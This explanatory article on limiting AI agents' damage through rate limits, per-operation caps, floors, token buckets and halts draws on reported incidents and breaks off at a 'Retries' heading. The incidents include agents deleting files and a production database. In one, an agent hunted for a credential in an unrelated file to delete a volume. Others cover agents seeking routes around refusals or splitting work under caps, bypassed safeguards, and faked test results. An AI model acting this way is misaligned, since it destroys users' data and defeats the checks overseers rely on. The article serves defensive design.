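# Rate limits, circuit breakers and blast-radius caps for AI agents

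## Why limit the volume of an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Companies use agents to write software, run servers, answer customers and make purchases. With the access it needs for this work, an agent can also delete, send, buy or reconfigure the wrong things faster than a person can follow. Limits on volume are one safeguard. They restrict how much an agent can change at once, how often it can act and what it can reach, so that a mistake stays small enough to recover from. Stock exchanges, trading firms and cloud providers relied on similar controls long before agents existed.

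In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 files of a live project in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies, not the originals, and ten of eleven repair jobs had gone well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of the project. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) explains that an existing script could not refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them and emptied the folders at the other end, and it had finished before the agent admitted the mistake. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, 7,332 in the old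 copy and 48,218 in the working project. The script also damaged the local Git history, from which the developer might have restored the files, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere.

All this rests on one person's account. The post has since disappeared, and Antipov noted that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss. But this type of accident is not limited to one vendor. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by Thibault Sottiaux about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Sottiaux, in a handful of cases GPT-5.6 had tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory instead, mostly when users ran it with full access and no sandbox.

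The September script deleted about 48,000 files, at roughly 466 a second. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds to read and approve each deletion, the script could have removed about 14,000 files in the time it took to approve one. Reviewing all 48,000 would take 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks.

### Why approval does not keep up

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a loop. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. A program called the harness may ask the user to approve the call, then executes it and returns the result, and the model issues its next call. A session can run to hundreds of rounds. Any approval prompt covers the whole call, not each file it affects. A tool call that changes something outside the model, such as a deletion, a payment, a message or a new configuration, is an action. By that definition,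 the September deletion was probably a single action, since one script did all of it. A developer who checked the script beforehand would have seen code for clearing out an old copy, but no list of the 48,218 live files it was about to remove.

The same gap between the text of a prompt and the effect of a command appears in the 290 public reports of file damage and leaks that Zhong and colleagues collected, dated February 2024 to March 2026. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a decision. In 80, the action was approved automatically, a setting users accept because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The agents often seemed not to notice the damage. In 68% of the cases that record a reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing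 had happened. Of the reports that record whether recovery was possible, 40% describe a loss that was partly or wholly permanent. These percentages are shares of reported harm and are little guide to how often agents cause it, because people don't report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which people rarely refused a dangerous command, even when the permission prompt showed it plainly. A research vendor put 1,053 paid testers through coding sessions and, partway through each, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are presumably harmless.

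Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, and testers in a practice environment had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer guarding a live database may well do better. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which used a different design, also found high approval rates. Its participants worked through a simulated day of 18 actions and approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts, depending on the permission system. The 67% came from the group that had first written four rules of its own. This doesn't show that writing rules made people careless, because the rules also determined which actions reached a prompt.

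Asking for approval more often does not fix this and may make it worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guards. One sends its reviewer five requests, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth harmless one the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit, so a malicious action among them goes through. On this view, attention is limited, and every trivial prompt uses some of it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners report that they click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip the review when time is short. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goal while also judging the accuracy, safety and likely consequences of each step. Attackers can also exploit the habit of approving without reading, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety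 Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

An automatic check does not tire. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat however long the session ran. Inside the company, it stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. But it let the other 116 test commands through, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A refusal also may not end the attempt because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* observes, agents are designed to look for another path. Any reviewer, human or automatic, will let some wrong actions through. Because agents act at machine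 speed, the harm then depends heavily on how many more wrong actions can follow before something stops the agent.

### A bound on the loss

Assume, then, that every check has failed and the agent is doing the wrong thing as fast as it can. The loss still has a ceiling:

**loss ≤ min(V, h × N)**

V is the value within the agent's reach, h is the most harm one action can do, and N is the most actions possible before a halt takes effect. N includes in-flight work, meaning actions that have already started when the halt arrives. N actions that each do at most h cannot do more than h × N in total, and the agent cannot destroy what it cannot reach. The smaller of V and h × N therefore quantifies the blast radius, which is everything a single failure could damage before something stops it. V and h need the same unit, such as files, euros or customers contacted.

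Isolation sets V, scope caps set h, and rate limits, spending ceilings and halts set N.

Isolation keeps systems and data out of the agent's reach. A scope cap limits how much one operation may change, such as the number of rows it deletes or people it emails. A rate limit restricts how many actions the agent may take in a period of time, and a spending ceiling makes the system refuse spending beyond a set amount.

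Suppose a limiter allows a burst of 100 deletions and then 100 a minute. A token bucket produces this pattern by refilling permits steadily and letting unused ones build up. If a halt takes effect after five minutes, N is 100 + 5 × 100 = 600. If each deletion removes one file, the agent can destroy at most 600 files, compared with about 140,000 in five minutes at the September speed. If the agent can reach only 400 files, V is the smaller quantity and the bound falls to 400. The calculation counts time until the halt takes effect, which may be later than when a person or monitor decides on it. If the order takes another 30 seconds to reach the agent, N rises to 650.

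A limiter's effect depends heavily on what it counts. In September, one tool call probably removed all 48,218 files. A limiter that counted tool calls would have used one permit for that call and let the script run to the end. In the bound, h was as large as everything the script could reach, so h × N gave no protection and only V was left as a limit. A limiter that counted files at the point of deletion would have used up its burst allowance in about a fifth of a second and let through 271 deletions in 103 seconds.

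Two of the quantities, h and V, are easy to set too low. Deleting a file does little harm while a backup exists, and deleting the backup does little harm while the file exists, but whichever deletion comes second destroys the last copy. This happened in the September loss, when the Git history was lost along with the files. The safe value for h is therefore the most that any one action can add to the loss, whatever the agent has done before it. V has to include whatever the agent could open with a credential it comes across (a key or identity that gives access to a service). Zhong and colleagues found harm outside the project folder in 42% of the incidents and attack demonstrations they analysed, so the folder in which an agent starts is a poor estimate of its reach.

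### Bounding damage without judging it

The limiter counts deletions but does not check whether they are correct. An agent that deletes 90 wrong files stays within the burst of 100, so the limiter does not stop it. An agent correctly deleting 5,000 obsolete files would need 49 minutes under the same limiter, and the halt after five minutes would stop it with only 600 deleted. A false trip occurs when a limit or halt blocks legitimate work like this, and avoiding false trips is much of the difficulty in choosing the numbers.

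OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* includes rate limiting among the measures that "will not prevent" wrong actions but can limit the damage, because fewer of them can happen in a given period and there is more time to detect them through monitoring. To prevent wrong actions, it recommends giving the agent fewer tools and narrower permissions, and having a person approve high-impact actions. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

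A volume limit also doesn't help against an action that is unacceptable even once. One payment can empty an account, and nobody can make a leaked password secret again. When N is 1, the bound is h (or V, if that is smaller). If that is too much, someone has to reduce h or require a person to approve the action. Approval is more likely to work here than in a stream of routine prompts, because the reviewer sees few requests and each one matters. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this but don't prove it. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, though some of the rejected plans were no doubt harmless and just not what the user wanted.

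### Meanings of "circuit breaker"

The term "circuit breaker" comes from the electrical device that cuts the current when it gets too high. The term has at least three other uses relevant to AI or to precedents for limiting it. On stock exchanges, a circuit breaker suspends trading across the market after prices fall by a set amount. "Trading halt" is a less ambiguous name for this.

In software, a circuit breaker is a component that blocks further calls once a failure condition holds, such as a service returning too many errors in a row. The security company Adversa AI says circuit breakers help contain the blast radius of an ordinary software bug. It argues that agents weaken this containment because they act faster than humans can react and form new links to tools and data while they run. For an agent, the condition might be a run of failed calls or a sudden jump in deletions. Blocking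 further calls reduces the number of actions the agent completes. Halt design covers which conditions to choose and when to let calls resume.

AI researchers also use the term "circuit breaker" for a training method that disrupts the internal activity that leads a model towards harmful output. This method changes what the model tends to produce, but it does not limit how many deletions or payments can follow when the training fails, so it is not a circuit breaker in the software sense.

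## Capping how much one operation can change

A scope cap has to keep h, the most harm one action can do, small enough that limiting the number of actions is useful.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The deletion took one request and about nine seconds. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a test copy of the system). It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting provider Railway. It looked for another credential to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created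 that credential to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway's API carried out the request without a confirmation step.

Crane wrote that the backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore, he wrote, was three months old. Thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account soon afterwards in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it recovered all the data, either from those backups or by some other means. The agent's request had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days after the deletion.

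Crane, the founder, wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow what a credential could do. Abdelwahab, from Railway, lists three narrower kinds and explains that this one covered the whole account, partly because Railway's set-up page did not make the choice clear. In a later retelling, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) writes that the agent used a key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, then looked for the backups and deleted them separately. Both first-hand accounts contradict this. The difference matters for setting limits. A limit of one destructive call would have saved the backups in Smith's version, but it would not have helped in the actual case because there was only one call.

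Railway responded by making deletions through its API reversible. Its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could undo the deletion, but deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, as a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* when another customer lost a volume on 13 April. A week after the PocketOS loss, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). A delay like this reduces h without a cap if someone notices in time and the agent can't cut the delay short. It also causes few false trips, since legitimate deletions still go through. But there is no equivalent for an email that has reached its recipient, and often none for a payment.

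### Deletions in Cyera's collection

Cyera, a company that sells data security products, included PocketOS in a collection of public incident reports. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, started from 7,246 records dated September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and then reviewed the results by hand. They ended up with 344 verified cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker. The published breakdown is as follows:

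| Type of harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deletion of data, code or cloud resources | 65 |
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards or excess privileges | 59 |
| Disruption of services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 |

These add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Some cases may appear under two headings, or the breakdown may cover a wider set, so the exact make-up of the 188 is unknown. Deletion is the largest group, at 30% of the 218 entries.

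The collection has other weaknesses. Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Some entries, such as a Sears customer service chatbot whose records were openly accessible online, have little to do with an agent taking actions. The account of PocketOS describes some data as permanently lost, although Railway reported a full recovery. Public reports probably also favour spectacular losses, and Halamish and Tokarev expect that companies rarely disclose leaks and access-control failures. Still, the table gives a rough idea of where scope caps can help. They apply to mass deletions and some financial losses, but do little against leaked secrets or invented test results.

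### Choosing the unit

The PocketOS agent deleted one volume, so even a cap of one volume per request would have allowed the deletion. The harm came from losing the data on that volume. A useful cap would have limited the number of rows deleted or the number of customers whose data was on the volume, or set the number of production volumes an agent may delete to zero.

A cap on email recipients can also fail to limit how many people a message reaches. NCU, a university that uses Microsoft 365, lists the service's standard limits as 500 recipients per message, 10,000 recipients a day and 30 messages a minute. But a distribution list in an organisation's shared address book counts as one recipient, and a reply on Microsoft's forum confirms that this applies to both recipient limits. In *DistributionGroup with 20.000+ recipients, will it hit the recipient limits?*, an administrator at a community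 college asked about a list of more than 20,000 students. One message to that list would count as one of the day's 10,000 recipients, so an agent that picked the wrong list could email every student on it without coming near either recipient limit.

Microsoft's Exchange limits cover this gap by requiring large distribution groups either to restrict who may write to them or to have a person approve messages. A company that runs its own check on an agent's email can instead expand every list and count the people on it.

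Agents that move money need a cap on the amount, because the number of payments is a poor guide to how much they move. Halamish and Tokarev describe a user's report that Claude Code, told to close one cryptocurrency position, made an apparently routine transfer of about 1,446 USDT (a currency pegged to the dollar) between the user's accounts. That was nearly the whole available balance. A cap tied to the size of the position would have blocked the transfer if the position was smaller than the balance.

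The following units are a reasonable starting point:

| Operation | Count that misses the harm | Better count |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a folder | Folders or commands | Files inside, including files reached through links |
| Changing a database | Statements | Rows, including rows in linked tables |
| Sending email | Entries in the address field | People, after expanding every list |
| Paying or transferring | Payments | Amount of money |
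| Removing servers | Commands | Share of capacity, and capacity left |

Sometimes a cap in one unit is not enough. An agent that updates 50 rows may be correcting 50 spelling mistakes in one customer's notes or changing the bank details of 50 customers. A cap of 500 rows and another of 10 customers would allow the corrections and stop the changes to bank details. Overwrites also need to count toward any cap on deletions, since an update that blanks a column destroys its contents.

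### Counting before the change becomes final

The simplest way to enforce a cap is to count the affected objects first and refuse the whole operation if there are too many. Microsoft's Entra Connect, which copies a company's user directory to the cloud, allows up to 500 deletions per export by default. If more are waiting, it stops before deleting any of them and emails the administrator, who can review the pending deletions. A common cause of such mass deletions is a configuration change that nobody thought of as a deletion. For example, renaming an organisational unit can remove every account inside it from the copy. An agent tidying up a directory could easily make the same mistake, and a reviewer who saw only the rename would have little reason to object.

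If the deletions are intended, the administrator turns off the check, runs the export and turns the check back on. Microsoft advises organisations that often exceed 500 deletions to raise the threshold instead of leaving the check disabled. The same advice makes sense for agents, because even a high cap stops the largest mistakes.

A preliminary count can go out of date. If a query finds 90 matching rows and another program adds 5,000 more before the deletion runs, the deletion may remove all 5,090. One solution is to save the identifiers of the 90 rows and delete only those. Another is a transaction, which groups database changes so that they all take effect or none do. With a cap of 100 rows, the steps are:

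1. The service that runs the agent's statements opens a transaction.
2. It executes the deletion and reads how many rows the database reports as deleted.
3. If the number is 100 or less, it commits the transaction, which makes the deletion permanent.
4. If the number is 101 or more, it rolls the transaction back, which restores the rows.

The service has to control the commit, since an agent that could commit its own changes could skip the check. Even with the check, a mistaken deletion of ten million rows may tie up the table while the database carries it out and then undoes it, so it is often better to run a quick count of the matching rows first and keep the transaction as a second check.

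The number of deleted rows a database reports can be misleading, because it usually leaves out rows deleted automatically in linked tables. If deleting 80 customers also deletes their 4,000 orders, the database may report 80, and the operation passes a cap of 100. The check should count the linked rows too, or the database should refuse to delete a customer who still has orders. Some statements also cannot be rolled back. In the MySQL database, dropping a table takes effect at once, even inside a transaction. An agent under a row cap should not have permission to run such statements.

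MySQL has a safe-updates mode for beginners, also called `--i-am-a-dummy`. It rejects an update or deletion unless the statement selects rows by a key or limits their number. This catches the common mistake of leaving out the condition, which would change every row in the table. But the mode doesn't cap how many rows a statement can change, and it would allow a deletion with a limit of one million. It also cuts query results off at 1,000 rows by default, so a check that lists the matching rows would find 1,000 even if a million match. The check should use `COUNT(*)` instead.

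Some tools stop partway through an operation instead of refusing to start it. The file-copying tool rsync can delete files from a copy when they no longer exist in the original. According to the manual page *rsync(1)*, the option `--max-delete=100` makes it delete up to 100 files or directories, skip the remaining deletions and end with an error code. The loss from one run stays within the cap, but the copy may match neither its old state nor the intended one. For this reason, Mare (2014), in *don't sync if it would result in more than NUM deletions*, asked for an option to refuse the whole run. A trial run can count the deletions first, but Mare found this impractical for a nightly copy of 4 terabytes. In 2005, rsync's developer Wayne Davison had already suggested counting deletions with a trial run in Samba's *Bug 2408*, and had no plans to make rsync check the number before deleting.

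Refusing the whole operation is usually the better default for an agent, because half-finished changes are hard to repair and the agent may try to repair them itself. For example, if the system emails a price change to the first 500 of 3,000 customers and then stops, someone has to work out who received it. The transaction method doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo, so the system has to do the count before it acts.

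### Absolute caps, percentages and floors

An absolute cap such as 500 objects is easy to understand, but it means different things in different places. In a directory of 400 people it protects nobody. In a directory of a million it limits the loss to 0.05%, and may block routine work. A percentage adjusts to the size of the collection but allows very large losses from big ones. Applying both and letting the smaller number decide avoids the worst of each:

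| Objects in the collection | Cap of 500 allows | Cap of 5% allows | Both together allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 500 |

Percentage caps can stop legitimate operations in small collections. Rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage, has a mode for keeping two folders identical. Rclone's *Bisync* explains that this mode aborts by default if a run would delete more than 50% of the files on either side. A user who had lowered the limit to 20% reported in *Bisync --max-delete behavior conflicts with --track-renames during directory renames* that renaming one folder stopped the run. The folder held nine of the ten files, and the check counted all nine as deleted before the program could recognise the rename. The user could continue only with an option that bypasses the check entirely. An exception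 allowing, for example, nine deletions in that run would have kept some protection.

A floor sets the minimum that must remain, whatever the size of the change. The lowest floor is one file. In ordinary runs, for example, Rclone refuses to synchronise if either folder is unexpectedly empty, because the cause is more often a disconnected disk than someone wanting to delete everything.

AWS added a stricter floor after S3, its file storage service, failed in Northern Virginia on 28 February 2017. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* traces the outage to one command. An authorised employee was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing. One input was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended, including some that supported two other subsystems. One of these subsystems held the location of every object stored in the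 region, and the other allocated space for new objects. Both needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 was back to normal 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the individual service entries on its status page because the tool for editing them depended on S3.

A person made this mistake, but an agent with the same tool could pass the same wrong input. AWS had designed S3 to survive the loss of many servers, and removing them was a routine operation. AWS concluded that the tool allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly. It made the tool remove capacity more slowly and added a check that blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. AWS did not publish the new removal rate or the minimums.

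The two changes protect against different mistakes. Suppose a subsystem has 1,000 servers and needs 600. With the floor alone, a mistaken command to remove 700 servers fails, but a mistaken command to remove 300 succeeds immediately. If the tool removes only five servers a minute, removing 300 takes an hour, and an operator who notices after ten minutes has lost 50. Slowing an operation gives people time to react even when it is within its cap, but this helps only if someone is watching and can cancel the rest.

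A floor also protects better than a percentage cap when an operation repeats. A 5% cap applies to what is left, so 14 successive runs can remove just over half of a large collection, and 45 runs can remove about 90%. A floor of 600 servers stays at 600 after any number of runs. However, a floor suits only things that can replace one another. Any 600 of the 1,000 servers may be enough, but a rental firm cannot drop 400 of its 1,000 bookings just because 600 remain. For records like these, a floor at best guards against total loss, and most of the protection has to come from a cap on what the agent removes.

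### The splitting problem

A scope cap applies to each operation separately. With a cap of 100 rows, an agent can make 100 deletions of 100 rows each and remove 10,000 rows without being refused. At two deletions a second, this takes 50 seconds. In the bound, h and N are both 100.

A cap on each operation does not limit the total across repeated operations, a problem that affected scheduled file copies long before AI agents. A contributor quoted in *Prevent --max-delete from deleting any files?* pointed out that a daily rsync job with a deletion cap would still remove all the files over several days. A cap of 1,000 would empty a copy of 5,000 files in five nights. Refusing oversized operations, as Entra Connect does, prevents this when all the deletions arrive together, but not when they arrive in smaller groups. Microsoft's *How to prevent accidental deletions* notes that synchronisation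 runs every 30 minutes, so the threshold of 500 applies to each half hour. A process that deleted 500 accounts in every cycle could remove 24,000 in a day.

An agent may split its work without intending to evade the cap. Database engineers routinely divide large deletions into batches to keep each transaction short, and a coding agent is likely to know the technique. If it asks to delete 5,000 rows and gets the error "maximum 100 rows per statement", the obvious next step is to delete them in fifty batches. The error message can make this less likely by stating that the deletion needs a person's approval and that the agent should not split it. The system could also send the full request to that person. But an agent can ignore instructions in an error message, so a second limit is still necessary.

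That second limit is cumulative and adds up the rows over a period. With a cap of 100 rows per operation and a total of 1,000 a day, the system allows ten 100-row deletions and refuses the eleventh. Before allowing an operation, the system should add its size to the running total and check the result against the limit. If it only checks whether the total has already reached 1,000, an agent that has deleted 999 rows can delete another 100 and finish at 1,099. Without the scope cap, that last deletion could be any size, so the cumulative limit does not replace the scope cap.

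The daily total has to use the same unit as the cap on each operation. A daily limit of 1,000 deletion statements would still let an agent delete 100,000 rows if each statement could delete 100. The total also has to include different ways of causing the same loss, so that 600 deleted rows and 600 blanked rows count as 1,200. It should not reset when the agent opens a new connection or session, since agents often do this during normal work.

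## Limiting actions per minute, hour and day

If a system limits an agent to deleting 1,000 rows per day and resets the count at midnight, the agent can delete 1,000 rows at 23:59 and another 1,000 at 00:01. Rate limiters differ mainly in how they treat bursts like this.

### Fixed and sliding windows

A limiter that resets its count at set times uses a fixed window. For a limit of 1,000 rows a day, it works like this:

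1. At midnight, the limiter sets the count to zero.
2. When the agent asks to delete rows, the limiter adds their number to the count.
3. If the result is 1,000 or less, it stores the new count and allows the deletion.
4. If the result is higher, it keeps the old count and refuses.

This method can admit double the limit where two windows meet, as Guan (2026) notes in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*. A 24-hour period can overlap two calendar days, each of which allows 1,000 rows, so the actual maximum is 2,000 rows in 24 hours. A company that can tolerate losing only 1,000 rows in that time would have to set the daily limit at 500.

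A sliding window has no fixed boundary at which the count resets. The limiter stores the time and size of each deletion, discards entries older than 24 hours and adds up the rest before allowing another deletion, so no 24-hour period can exceed 1,000 rows. This takes more memory than a fixed window. With a limit of 100 requests per user, Guan calculates 800 MB for a million users, compared with 16 MB for fixed windows. The difference matters to a large website but hardly to a company running agents. At 8 bytes per entry, 1,000 agents with 1,000 actions a day each would need 8 MB.

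Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, uses an estimate that takes fewer computing resources. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats gives the example of a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5. In a test on 400 million requests, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them.

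The estimate assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spread, which is a poor assumption for a runaway script. An agent that makes 50 requests in the last half-second of one minute can make another 49 in the next 59 seconds, for a total of 99 within a minute, nearly twice the limit. For actions that can do serious damage, an exact count is better, even though it uses more memory.

### Token buckets

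A token bucket has two settings, a capacity b and a refill rate r. It starts with b permits and gains r permits per unit of time, and any permits above b are lost. An action that uses one permit goes ahead if the bucket holds at least one. Otherwise the limiter refuses or delays the action and leaves the bucket as it was. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a bucket with four permits that gains one every three milliseconds. If six data packets arrive one millisecond apart, the first five pass and the sixth fails because the bucket then holds only two thirds of a permit.

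The most that can pass in any period of length T follows from counting permits:

- At the start of the period, the bucket holds at most b.
- During the period, it gains at most r × T.
- Each action uses one permit, and the bucket can't go below zero.

So at most b + rT actions can pass. Aboul-Magd gives the same bound for network traffic in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*. If actions use different numbers of permits, the bound applies to the total number of permits used.

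The burst allowance is easy to forget when converting a daily limit into a bucket. A bucket with a capacity of 1,000 and a refill of 1,000 a day admits up to 2,000 actions in its first 24 hours. To stay within 1,000, the capacity and the daily refill must add up to 1,000, for example a capacity of 200 and a refill of 800 a day.

Refilling an allowance steadily keeps legitimate users from being locked out for long. Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, used to count most requests over a week. Frank (2025) reports in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* that customers could use up a week's allowance in moments by repeating one request, and then had to wait for days. Let's Encrypt changed one of these limits to refill gradually, which cut the wait to about 1.4 days, and later adopted a variant of the token bucket throughout. But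 a faulty agent also keeps receiving permits, so a token bucket only slows it down, and a halt or a person is still needed to stop it.

### Actions running at once

A concurrency limit caps how many actions run at the same time. Each action takes a slot when it starts and frees the slot when it finishes. Guan's version also frees a slot after a timeout, so a crashed task can't hold it forever.

An agent with five slots can complete 30 actions a minute if each takes ten seconds, but 3,000 if each takes a tenth of a second, so a concurrency limit is no substitute for a rate limit. It does ensure that at most five actions are under way when a halt arrives. GitHub's *Best practices for using the REST API* recommends combining the two by sending requests one at a time and waiting at least a second between writes.

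### Combining short and long windows

Suppose an agent may delete 1,000 files a day and has no other limit. At the speed of the September script, it would delete all 1,000 in just over two seconds. A limit of 100 a minute would prevent that, but if it were the only limit, an agent wrongly deleting one file every two seconds would never reach it and could delete 43,200 in a day.

With both limits, the fast script needs at least nine minutes to reach 1,000 deletions, which gives a monitor or a person time to step in. The slow agent reaches the daily limit after 33 minutes. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) write in *The Irreversibility Budget* that "short windows bound bursts, longer windows bound campaigns". GitHub limits requests that create content in the same way, generally allowing 80 a minute and 500 an hour (*Rate limits for the REST API*). A program making 80 of these requests a minute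 reaches the hourly limit after about six minutes.

The limiter should check every window before it counts an action against any of them. Otherwise, an action blocked by the daily limit still uses up part of the minute's allowance.

### Separate limits for reads and writes

An agent may read 500 files to prepare one edit. A limit of 600 actions a minute across all types of action allows this, but it also allows 600 deletions. A limit low enough to keep deletions to a safe number would block the reading.

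Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, limits both the number of requests and, for some operations, the number of servers affected. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists a typical bucket of 100 permits for read requests, refilled at 20 a second, and one of 50 for changes, refilled at 5 a second. A separate bucket for permanently shutting down servers holds 1,000 permits, one per server, and gains 20 a second. A customer's agent could therefore terminate 1,000 servers at once and 2,200 within a minute. AWS sets these limits to protect its own service and share it fairly, so customers who want to limit damage to their own servers need tighter ones.

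Reversible and irreversible writes need separate limits. Editing a file under version control is reversible, while sending an email is not. Some actions are reversible only for a limited time. Railway, for example, can restore a deleted volume for 48 hours, after which the deletion is permanent. An agent might be allowed 600 reads, 60 reversible writes and 5 irreversible writes a minute, although the right numbers depend on its normal work. Reads need a limit as well, because an agent can copy a whole customer database using only reads.

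The agent must not choose an action's class itself. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, a trusted registry identifies each action from the tool and the request. If it can't identify an action, it applies the matching class that uses up the most of the agent's allowance.

### Weighting actions

An alternative is to give all actions one budget and charge more for some than for others. GitHub charges one point for most read requests and five for most writes, with a limit of 900 points a minute. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which covers changes to settings and permissions. Their proposal charges for privileges by the minute while an agent holds them, but the same weights could apply to single actions. With 900 points a minute, an agent that did only one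 kind of action could do this many:

| Weights | Reads | Writes | Administrative changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action costs 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| GitHub's 1 and 5 | 900 | 180 | 180 |
| 1, 3 and 9 | 900 | 300 | 100 |

The weights have to reflect the harm the limit is meant to contain. *Right to History* (2026) describes an agent system that assigns a weight of 0 to observing, 10 to creating, 15 to changing and at least 25 to executing a program. These weights are based on measurements of how much work each action causes the system. They are reasonable for preventing overload, but a change that destroys a customer's records counts only 1.5 times as much as creating an empty file.

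Mohammadi and Bindschaedler limit agents with a budget for losses. Each action uses up an amount based on the loss likely to remain after any recovery, so a cancelled draft order uses far less of the budget than a signed long-term contract. They tested this in a simulation of purchasing agents with a shared budget of $250,000. Each dollar spent used 52 cents of the budget, an estimate of the unrecoverable part that was expected to be too low in only 5% of cases. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones, limits on individual purchases let all of it through, while the budget stopped it at $459,000 however small the pieces were. This protection depends on estimating the losses correctly, and losses could exceed the budget when the simulation mislabelled purchases.

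One weighted budget can't easily replace separate limits for reads and deletions. If an agent has 900 points a minute and each read uses one, each permanent deletion would have to use 180 points to keep deletions to five a minute. An agent that had already read 721 files in that minute would have 179 points left and could not delete anything.

If a token bucket deducts permits according to the size of each action, its capacity also caps the scope of a single request. For example, if each deleted row uses one permit and the bucket holds 100, a request to delete 101 rows can never pass.

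### Delay, reject or ask

When an agent reaches a limit, the system can hold the action until there is room, refuse it or ask a person.

Delaying actions that exceed a limit causes the least disruption. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents' calls to AI models, holds each call until an old entry leaves the rate-limit window, and it halves the number of simultaneous calls when it gets an error. But queuing actions with outside effects can be hazardous. If an agent queues 500 emails at five a minute, the last one leaves 100 minutes later, when its content may be out of date. Halting the agent must also empty the queue, or the emails will keep going out after it has stopped.

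An agent that is refused learns at once that it can't continue, though it may look for a way around the limit. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, recommends refusing with the standard web response 429 ("too many requests"), a fixed error code and, if possible, the time to wait.

Asking a person for approval suits work that is legitimate but unusually large. Parkinson and colleagues would send the owner a single batched request when the budget runs out. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would record an approval as a separate exception, so that it does not loosen the limit for later actions. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* warns that approval gates can defeat the purpose of automation.

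When an agent exceeds a limit, the length of the wait is a good guide to how the system should respond. If the agent exceeds a per-minute limit on reads or reversible writes, it can usually wait a few seconds. At a daily limit the wait may last hours, so the system should refuse the action and tell someone. Asking a person to approve irreversible actions is safer than queueing them, provided the limit is high enough that these requests stay rare.

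### Retries

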